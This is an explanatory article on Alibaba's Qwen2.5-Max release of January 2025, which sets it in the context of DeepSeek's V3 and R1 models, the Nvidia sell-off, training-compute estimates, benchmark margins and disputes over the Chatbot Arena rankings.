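# Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max and the DeepSeek moment of January 2025

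## Alibaba, DeepSeek and the market shock before the release

Qwen2.5-Max is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 29 January 2025. A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using parameters, which are numbers it has learned from a very large body of text. The release came nine days after DeepSeek, a Chinese startup that belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, published its model R1, and two days after alarm about DeepSeek caused the largest one-day loss of market value in US history. Alibaba said its model beat DeepSeek's earlier V3, which made the release look like a reply. Whether Alibaba developed the model in response to DeepSeek, or only chose the release date in response, depends partly on what the two companies had been doing before that week.

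### Alibaba's open and closed models

Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models. Alibaba began testing the first of them with users in April 2023, and from August it published the weights (parameters) of several versions. Anyone can download a model with open weights, run it on their own machines and train it further, within the terms of its licence. But Alibaba kept its most advanced models on its own servers, and developers could use them only through an API (application programming interface), paying by the token.

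The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes both open-weight and API-only models from the generation to which Qwen2.5-Max belongs. Alibaba published the weights of models in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and released five of the seven under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Each size came as a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an instruct model, which had been trained further to follow instructions. Two more models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, were available only through Alibaba Cloud. The Qwen Team described them as competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o respectively. Both were mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many sub-networks and run only a few of them for each token. The report's table of layers, attention heads and licences covers only the seven open models.

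Keeping Qwen2.5-Max closed was consistent with Alibaba's existing policy. The company already offered the MoE models of this generation only through its API, and it had used the "Max" label for another closed model, the image-reading Qwen-VL-Max. There was also a business reason. According to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* (May 2024), the large Chinese companies treated their models as a "storefront" and hoped to earn their money on the cloud services behind it.

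### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek first put pressure on these companies through its prices. On 6 May 2024 it released DeepSeek-V2, a model with 236 billion parameters, and charged 1 yuan per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million tokens of output. Baidu was then asking 120 yuan per million for the output of its Wenxin 4.0. Over the next two weeks one company after another cut its prices:

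| Date in May 2024 | Company | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | DeepSeek | V2 at 1 yuan (input) and 2 yuan (output) |
| 11 | Zhipu AI | GLM-3-Turbo from 5 yuan to 1 yuan |
| 15 | ByteDance | Doubao at 0.8 yuan |
| 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21 | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free |

Alibaba cut prices by as much as 97%, Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters in *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models*. The cuts applied to nine Qwen models, both commercial and open, according to Le's *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market* in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*. Alibaba charged for its open-weight models when customers chose to run them on its servers.

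The press disagreed about who started the price cuts. KrASIA named DeepSeek-V2 as the catalyst, while Lim's (2024) Fortune article, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, left out DeepSeek and described Alibaba as responding to ByteDance. Both accounts are possible, since ByteDance's price came nine days after DeepSeek's and Alibaba's new price was just below ByteDance's. Either way, Alibaba had responded to a rival within about two weeks. On 31 December it cut prices again, by up to 85% on its Qwen-VL image models (NBC Miami, *Alibaba slashes prices on large language models by up to 85%*). Companies can change prices much faster than they can train a large model, which takes months.

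### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, with open weights and a long account of how it had built the model. V3 is an MoE model. Like most language models it consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts: an attention mechanism, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, a set of 257 smaller networks, the "experts", replaces the single feed-forward network. One of them is a shared expert that runs for every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a token passes through such a layer as follows:

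1. The token arrives as a vector u, a list of 7,168 numbers that represents it in its context.
2. A router scores u against each of the other 256 experts. Expert i has a vector eᵢ of its own, and the score is sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ), a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the two vectors align.
3. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores. For this choice only, it adds a small correction to each score. Training lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones, so that the work stays evenly spread.
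4. The router divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives eight weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
5. The eight experts and the shared expert each process u. The layer then adds up u, the shared expert's output and the eight other outputs, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the total on.

The remaining 248 experts stay idle for that token in that layer, and the next MoE layer selects again from its own experts. V3 therefore has 671 billion total parameters, but only 37 billion (about 5.5%) are active, meaning they are used to process any one token. This design reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the experts.

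The saving shows up in the usual estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the forward pass through the model takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of about six. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many.

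Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model, so all its parameters are active, and the Qwen2.5 training set held 18 trillion tokens. If the 72B model was trained on all of them, the same rule gives about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice V3's figure. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests the V3 base model beat the Qwen base model on most benchmarks, including the MATH problem set (61.6 to 54.4) and the coding test HumanEval (65.2 to 53.0). Qwen kept a narrow lead on CMMLU, a Chinese multi-subject exam. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* called Qwen2.5-72B the best Chinese open model up to then, so Alibaba had lost that position a month before stock market investors reacted to DeepSeek.

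The same report contains the figure that later alarmed investors, $5.576 million for one training run. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's processors that complied with US export rules, and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, an extension to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. According to the report, the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips or staff. It leaves out R1 as well, although V3's post-training used outputs from a model in the R1 series.

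### R1 and the other releases of January 2025

DeepSeek launched a chat app running V3 on 10 January 2025 and released R1 on 20 January, according to Baptista's Reuters report *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had started this line of work with o1 in 2024 but had not explained how it trained the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training method.

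The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), begins with an experiment. DeepSeek took the V3 base model and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of good reasoning to copy. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and a program checked them, by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, in the simplified account of Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*; a second reward covered the format. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

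Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes the model more likely to write answers with positive values and less likely to write the others, with limits that keep each step small.

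The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. (A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the end point as 77.9%.) Its answers also grew longer during training, and it began to go back over its own steps. But it mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek started with a few thousand worked examples and alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above the December 2024 version of o1, and a little below o1 on tests of knowledge such as MMLU and GPQA Diamond. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that outside researchers later tried R1 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data tasks, and found that it was not the most accurate model but was among the best at balancing ability with cost.

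DeepSeek had used R1's outputs to train six smaller models, starting from the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The paper reported that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 55.5% on AIME. This was awkward for Alibaba because the model beat QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model Alibaba had released in November.

Other Chinese companies released models around the same time. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on 20 January, the same day as R1, and also claimed results comparable to o1's. Two days later ByteDance updated its flagship model and claimed it beat o1 on AIME, Baptista reported. MiniMax had released an open model with 456 billion parameters in mid-January, and on 27 January Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images and can operate a phone or a computer.

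Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, called the releases "psyops" against US announcements such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*, quoted him but also raised the possibility that companies were simply finishing work before the Lunar New Year holiday. The dates count against Wang's claim, because President Trump presented Stargate on 21 January, after R1, Kimi k1.5 and the MiniMax model had been released.

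### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday 27 January shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. McKenna (2025) reported in Fortune's *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that by mid-afternoon the chipmaker Broadcom was down more than 19% and the Nasdaq Composite index more than 3%. Shares in power companies that had gained from the demand for data centres also fell, with Constellation Energy down 20% and Vistra down more than a quarter.

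Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could match the best American models for a few million dollars, AI companies had less need of Nvidia's most expensive chips, and their spending plans were too large. The losses fit this explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that the main index of chip shares dropped over 9%, its worst day since 2020, while software shares fell much less. But by that Monday the cost figure was a month old and R1 had been out for a week. DeepSeek had since become much better known, and its app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store. Reports also conflated V3 and R1. McKenna presented the "under $6 million" figure alongside o1's reported development cost and R1's results, though DeepSeek had given that figure for V3's training run.

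Several people objected at once that cheaper AI could raise the demand for chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient use of a resource tended to increase its total consumption. If the cost of a task falls to a tenth and people then run twenty times as many tasks, total spending doubles. This depends on demand growing faster than prices fall, which nobody could show that Monday. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, added a point about reasoning models. They give better answers when they compute for longer, so they move some of the need for chips from training to everyday use. (Kahn also wrote that R1 could run on a laptop, which is true only of the small models trained on its outputs.)

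Others doubted DeepSeek's account of its hardware. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had secret access to 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but he gave no public evidence. The reported training run is plausible, however. Performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours requires each chip to average about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of an H800's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic. The work would take 54 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek said it used. This calculation doesn't establish how many other chips DeepSeek had for research.

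Nvidia's shares recovered part of the loss the next day. *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, a Bloomberg article by Reinicke, reports that a year later they stood 58% above their level after the sell-off, and that analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to make about $475 billion of capital investments in 2026. The spending cut that investors had feared did not happen. That outcome follows from Nadella's argument, but also from a simpler one that the policy researcher Miles Brundage made that weekend: a company with an efficient method still does better with more chips.

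## The release and Alibaba's claims, 28 and 29 January 2025

Sources date the release of Qwen2.5-Max to either 28 or 29 January. Alibaba published it on the evening of the 28th, Chinese New Year's Eve, according to Deutsche Welle's *阿里云推出AI旗舰模型 称超越DeepSeek-V3* (2025), and Reuters reported it the next day. The Qwen team, which builds the models, made its claims in a blog post. Alibaba Cloud, which sells access to them, made a larger claim in a statement on the Chinese messaging service WeChat.

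### What Alibaba disclosed

The Qwen team said it pretrained Max, an MoE model like DeepSeek-V3, on over 20 trillion tokens and then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest open model, had each used about 15 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's new AI model outperforms DeepSeek-V3*. Max was therefore trained on roughly a third more text than either.

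After pretraining alone, a model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token of those answers. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is much smaller and more carefully chosen.

RLHF then uses people's judgements of the model's own answers. In its standard form it works like this:

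1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring A is sigmoid(r_A − r_B). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.
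3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from its starting point, because it could otherwise learn strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

By January 2025, training on human preferences was the usual way to finish a chat model. Unlike the automatic checks that DeepSeek used for R1, human preferences also work for requests with no answer key, such as a letter or a summary, but they can reward wrong answers that people like. The Qwen team called its methods "curated" and gave no further detail. It listed reinforcement learning for better reasoning as future work.

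### What Alibaba left out

The Qwen team did not give the model's total or active parameter count. It also left out the number of experts, the chips, the training time and the cost, all of which DeepSeek had published for V3 a month earlier. It did not mention safety testing. The Decoder reported that Alibaba had not disclosed its data sources and that the model operates under the Chinese government's content restrictions. The announcement ended by asking researchers to cite the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, which appeared in December and does not describe Max.

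The missing active parameters matter most, because without them nobody can estimate the training compute. With 20 trillion tokens, the usual rule becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10¹⁴ × active parameters

| If Max had this many active parameters | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- |
| 18 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 37 billion, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
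| 72 billion, as in Qwen2.5-72B | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate for V3 is 3.3 × 10²⁴. Max may therefore have needed less computation than V3 or more than twice as much, and the true figure could fall outside the table's range. The cost is even less certain, since it also depends on the chips and how well Alibaba used them. Investors that week wanted to know how much a strong model had to cost, but Alibaba's announcement did not help them work that out. The research institute Epoch AI also leaves models out of its counts above various compute thresholds if it cannot estimate their training compute.

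Many descriptions of Max give it 325 billion parameters, but nothing Alibaba disclosed supports that number. Weights & Biases' *Qwen2.5-Max*, which the software company created on 28 January, gives the figure without a source. The figure also appears in ainotes' *Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max*, a blog post whose author had asked Alibaba's own chatbot to describe the model. That is poor confirmation, because a chatbot cannot count its own parameters and may be repeating what others have written.

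Even a correct total would not be enough to work out the compute, because the share of active parameters is unknown. If Max had 325 billion parameters and activated the same share as V3, about 18 billion would be active, as in the first row of the table. With a larger share, the active count could be several times higher. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LLMs* (2025), a list of models and prices, states that the company doesn't disclose the sizes of its commercial models. The only official hint is on Alibaba Cloud's product page *qwen-max*, which puts the model at "hundred-billion parameter scale". That would fit 325 billion, but also 150 billion or 900 billion.

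### Access and price

Anyone could try Max in Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chat site. Developers could use it through Alibaba Cloud's API under the name qwen-max-2025-01-25. The date identifies a snapshot, which doesn't change when Alibaba updates the model behind the general name "qwen-max". The API accepted requests in OpenAI's format, so developers could switch a program from GPT-4o to Max by changing the web address, the key and the model name. Alibaba did not release the weights, and Alibaba Cloud did not let customers fine-tune the model.

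The international version had a context window of 32,768 tokens, which is the most text it could handle in one request. Of these, up to 30,720 could be input and up to 8,192 could be output. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen2.5 Max* equates the window to about 48 A4 pages. The October 2025 list gave the same snapshot a context window of 131,072 tokens in mainland China.

| Model and market | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
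| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Max, international | $1.60 | $6.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Max, mainland China | $0.345 | $1.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3, introductory price until 8 February 2025 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3, regular price from then on | $0.27 | $1.10 |

Max cost customers outside China about six times V3's regular price. The difference inside China was only about a quarter, so Alibaba was competing with DeepSeek on price mainly in its home market.

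The prices for Max come from Alibaba Cloud's October 2025 list. The international prices match those in OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2025), a listing by a company that resells access to many models. Alibaba may have charged more on the first day. *Alibaba Qwen 2.5*, an online primer from early 2025, relayed user reports of $10 to $30 per million tokens. This is weak evidence, but if the users were right, Alibaba soon cut the price by more than three quarters.

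### Two wordings of the claim

In the WeChat statement, Alibaba Cloud said Max was on a par with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and outperformed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B "almost across the board", in Baptista's translation. Zhou, in *Alibaba launches new AI model that it says outperforms DeepSeek*, translated the same claim as "comprehensively outperformed" but limited it to certain benchmark tests.

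The Qwen team was more careful. It wrote that Qwen2.5-Max beat DeepSeek-V3 on four named benchmarks and had "competitive results" on others, including MMLU-Pro. It included scores for GPT-4o and Claude for comparison but did not claim that Qwen2.5-Max beat them.

The scores below are for the instruct models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-Max | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
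| Arena-Hard | Difficult requests from real users | 89.4 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| LiveBench | Mathematics, coding, reasoning, language and other skills, with regularly updated questions | 62.2 | 60.5 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 38.7 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 60.1 | 59.1 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | College-level questions in many subjects | 76.1 | 75.9 | 78.0 |

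(Singh (2025), in *How To Access Qwen2.5-Max?*, credits Llama with the 65 on GPQA-Diamond. The score was Claude's; DeepSeek's report on V3 gives Llama 51.1.)

The WeChat statement was accurate if judged by the number of tests won. Max beat V3 and Llama on all five tests and GPT-4o on four; GPT-4o led on MMLU-Pro with 77.0. "On a par" also fairly describes the results against Claude, which was ahead on three tests and behind on two. Some of the press went further than Alibaba had. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 2.5-Max AI model, saying it outperforms DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reported that the company claimed to have beaten Claude as well. It also took the 20 trillion training tokens as a sign of a smaller, more efficient model, although the number of training tokens does not indicate a model's size.

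A count of wins ignores the margins, and most of these were small. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so Max's 60.1% corresponds to 119 correct answers and V3's 59.1% to 117. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 198) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. This is roughly how far the score would typically move if the examiners drew another 198 questions of the same kind. For the difference between two models with independent errors, the figure is √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points. Max led by one.

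The two models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat sharper, because only the questions that just one model got right affect the difference. If there were 40 of these, a lead of two would mean that Max got 21 right and V3 got the other 19. Forty tosses of a fair coin usually produce a gap at least that large. The GPQA-Diamond result therefore gives no good reason to think that either model was better at science. By the same rough standard, even Claude's lead of 4.9 points over Max could be chance.

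Max's largest lead over V3 was 3.9 points, on Arena-Hard. With 500 requests in that benchmark, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so chance is a less likely explanation. Arena-Hard has no answer key. Another language model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 and chooses between them, as a stand-in for human preference. RLHF trains a model to produce preferred answers, so Max's lead was largest on the test that most resembles its training. Producing such answers is useful in a chat assistant, but it is little evidence that the model knows more. The Decoder called the overall lead modest for so much training data.

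### The base models, and the absence of R1

The Qwen team also compared Max's base model, but only with open-weight models: DeepSeek V3, Llama-3.1-405B and its own Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba could not test OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models because those companies sold access only to finished models. Alibaba likewise offered only the instruct version of Max, so outsiders could not check the base model's scores.

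The base-model scores were the stronger part of Alibaba's case. Max led V3 on all 11 benchmarks in the table that Singh reproduces, by an average of 4.5 points. Its lead ranged from 0.8 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to 9.3 on CRUX-O, in which a model must predict the output of a piece of code. For the instruct models, the average lead was 1.6. On MMLU-Pro, which appears in both comparisons, Max's lead fell from 4.6 points (69.0 to 64.4) for the base models to 0.2 for the instruct models. One explanation is that DeepSeek gained more from post-training, in which it used outputs from its R1 series. The Qwen team seems to have seen room for improvement there too, since it hoped that better post-training would improve the next version of Max.

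The comparison of base models may not be reliable, however. All of V3's scores in Alibaba's table match the ones DeepSeek had published, so Alibaba probably copied them. The scores for Qwen2.5-72B do not match. Alibaba gave it 64.6 on HumanEval and 62.1 on MATH, while DeepSeek gave it 53.0 and 54.4. The 11.6-point gap on HumanEval, perhaps caused by different prompts or a different way of extracting the answer, is larger than Max's 8.0-point lead over V3 on the same test. If Alibaba tested Max in its own way and took V3's scores from DeepSeek, some or all of that lead could come from the difference in method.

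Neither comparison included R1 or OpenAI's o1, which are reasoning models and so take longer and cost more per answer. Leaving them out was reasonable, since Max answered directly, as V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But R1 had just made DeepSeek famous, and a reader of the headlines could easily have supposed that Alibaba had beaten it. DeepSeek's own paper gave R1 71.5 on GPQA-Diamond, 84.0 on MMLU-Pro and 92.3 on Arena-Hard, all higher than Max. R1's lead on GPQA-Diamond was 11.4 points, more than twice the standard error of 4.9. *Alibaba's Answer to DeepSeek*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that Max performed worse than o1 and R1.

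### Was it a response to DeepSeek?

Baptista took the release date as a sign of the pressure on DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, because most people in China were at home with their families. He quoted nobody at Alibaba on why it chose that date. Deutsche Welle made the same argument but credited its article to Reuters, so it isn't an independent source for this interpretation.

Alibaba had almost certainly started building the model before R1 came out on 20 January. At the speed of V3's pretraining, which took 54 days on 2,048 chips, a model with the same number of active parameters would need 73 days to train on 20 trillion tokens. Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 of those chips to finish in the five days between R1's release and the snapshot of 25 January, with no time left for fine-tuning. A start after V3's publication in late December is harder to rule out on computing power alone,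 since about 5,000 chips could have done the work in a month. But designing and testing a model of this size also takes time, and the Qwen team wrote that it had been developing Max "concurrently" with V3.

The snapshot date also rules out the stock market as a cause, because Alibaba had fixed this version two days before Nvidia's shares fell. The company chose the date label itself, but printed it in the announcement and could not have changed it later to suit a story. Alibaba Cloud lists snapshots of two other commercial models, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Long, with the same date, which looks like a planned update of the whole range. It also lists Max snapshots from 28 April and 19 September 2024, 144 days apart. The next one followed after 128 days, so a new Max was about due.

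Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, later seemed to contradict the Qwen team's account of parallel work. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said that R1 had shown Alibaba it was behind, and that its engineering leads had told staff to cancel their New Year holiday and sleep in the office. "Within a few weeks, we launched our version," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba staff worked through holiday after DeepSeek breakthrough*. Tsai called this version "the Qwen series", which had existed since 2023, and didn't mention Max. Max came out as the holiday began, so work done during the holiday cannot have gone into it. He more likely meant the reasoning model QwQ, which Alibaba Cloud lists with a snapshot of 5 March and compares directly with R1. TechNode also quoted Tsai recalling Alibaba's internal reaction to DeepSeek's papers, "We were doing the same things", which agrees with the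 Qwen team's account.

The release date is harder to explain. Chinese companies often finish projects before the New Year, and Alibaba released several models that week. Alibaba Cloud's *阿里云通义千问发布多款AI大模型 多模态、长文本能力全面升级!* later presented Max together with Qwen2.5-VL and the long-text model Qwen2.5-1M. A company that only wanted to finish its work before the holiday would probably not have waited until the evening of New Year's Eve, though an ordinary delay of a day or two could have led to the same date. Nothing Alibaba has published shows that it moved the date. But it chose to name DeepSeek-V3 in its WeChat statement, one day after Nvidia's shares fell, and this made the release look like a response more than the date did.

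## What independent tests found

The first prominent outside result came from Chatbot Arena, a public site (later called LMArena) that ranks models by users' blind votes between two answers. On 4 February 2025, Qwen2.5-Max entered the site's overall ranking in seventh place. It ranked ahead of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, according to Global Times' *Another Chinese AI model, Alibaba’s Qwen2.5-Max, enters global top 10* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 shared third place with ChatGPT-4o. Alibaba (2025) announced that its model ranked first in mathematics and coding, and second on "hard prompts", a category of more complex requests.

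The ranking matched Alibaba's claims about V3 and Claude. It matched the claim about GPT-4o less well, because the ChatGPT version of that model ranked four places above Max. OpenAI updated the ChatGPT version separately from the ones it sold to developers, so Alibaba may have tested a weaker version.

### How votes become ranks

On Chatbot Arena a user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. A simple percentage of wins would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a rating R, and assumes that the chance of users preferring model A to model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

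P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

The published ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A leads model B by 20 points, A's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)), or about 53%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. Two models can therefore be several places apart even though users prefer the higher-ranked one only slightly more often.

Models can share a rank because each rating has a margin of error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning their confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. If three models have ratings of 1,360, 1,350 and 1,335, each give or take 8 points, the intervals of the top two overlap, so both rank first. Only the 1,360 model is clearly better than the third, which therefore ranks second. Qwen2.5-Max's first place in mathematics and coding means that no model was clearly better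 in those categories, but others may have shared the position. Ties are more likely in these categories than in the overall ranking because the categories have fewer votes. For two models 20 points apart, it takes about 1,200 direct votes for the difference in their win rates to reach two standard errors.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that the site favoured a few large companies. They examined two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. They acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

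One complaint was that a company could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the site between January and March 2025. Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because every measured rating contains some luck. If ten identical versions each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 15 points too high. When they submitted the same small Cohere model twice, it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

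Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared in the Arena far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Each appearance gives the provider a real user's request to train on. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Training on similar requests could also have contributed to Max's lead over V3 on Arena-Hard, though Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether it used any.

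The paper names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the companies that benefited most from private testing. Alibaba isn't on that list, which leaves open whether it tested several versions of Max.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy, published in March 2024, let any provider test as many versions as capacity allowed. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical Cohere models overlapped. It also rejected the paper's simulation of private testing, which put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The result depended on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen themselves. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes came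 in.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as an open model. LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the votes, not 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

The point about overlapping intervals is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because the bias comes from choosing the luckier of two equal results. New votes eventually remove that bias, but a company still gains an advantage by testing versions with real differences and releasing the one voters like best. LMArena regards this testing as a useful service. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that it encourages companies to tune their models to the site and hides how the rejected versions performed. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten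 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

The margin of error is a more definite problem for Max's rank than private testing. Alibaba announced the rank a week after the release, and a gap of a few points between neighbouring models would have meant little even if every provider had followed the same rules.

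### Tests with known answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, largely reproduced the scores Alibaba had published for Max. The model directory LLMBase lists the company's results as 58.7% on GPQA-Diamond (Alibaba reported 60.1%), 76.2% on MMLU-Pro (76.1%) and 35.9% on LiveCodeBench (38.7%). The difference on GPQA-Diamond is about three questions. LiveCodeBench regularly adds new problems, so two testers can get different scores by using problems from different months.

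Max also scored 83.5% on MATH-500, which consists of competition-style problems, and 33.7% on SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research. It scored 4.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many disciplines. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on that exam with tools.

Qwen2.5-Max scored 23.3% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, which equals seven problems out of 30. DeepSeek had reported 79.8% for R1. The use of different testers is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. Yet Max had ranked first in mathematics on Chatbot Arena. Most people who ask chatbots about mathematics don't ask competition problems. When both models solve an easier problem, users' votes may depend on which explanation is clearer or arrives sooner, so R1's ability to solve harder problems may earn it few extra votes.

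Epoch AI's Capabilities Index allows a broader comparison with the models Alibaba had named. The index combines results from many benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then fits all of them together so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores models actually got. This is the same kind of curve as in the Arena formula, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. A model can therefore get a rating without having taken every test. Epoch AI gave these values in 2026:

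| Model | Index | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 137.6–144.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 130.9–141.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 133.4 | 130.6–139.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.0 | 129.4–139.0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 127.0–133.3 |

Epoch AI calculated that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Max leads V3 by ten days of progress and trails R1 by more than five months. It leads GPT-4o by about three and a half months, though their intervals overlap. An earlier edition of the index, with wider intervals, put Max at 133.0 and GPT-4o at 129.8.

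These values are consistent with Alibaba's claim that Max is on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they somewhat support its claim about GPT-4o. They barely support the claim that Max outperformed V3, because a lead of 0.4 points is tiny compared with intervals about nine points wide.

### A poor result in code editing

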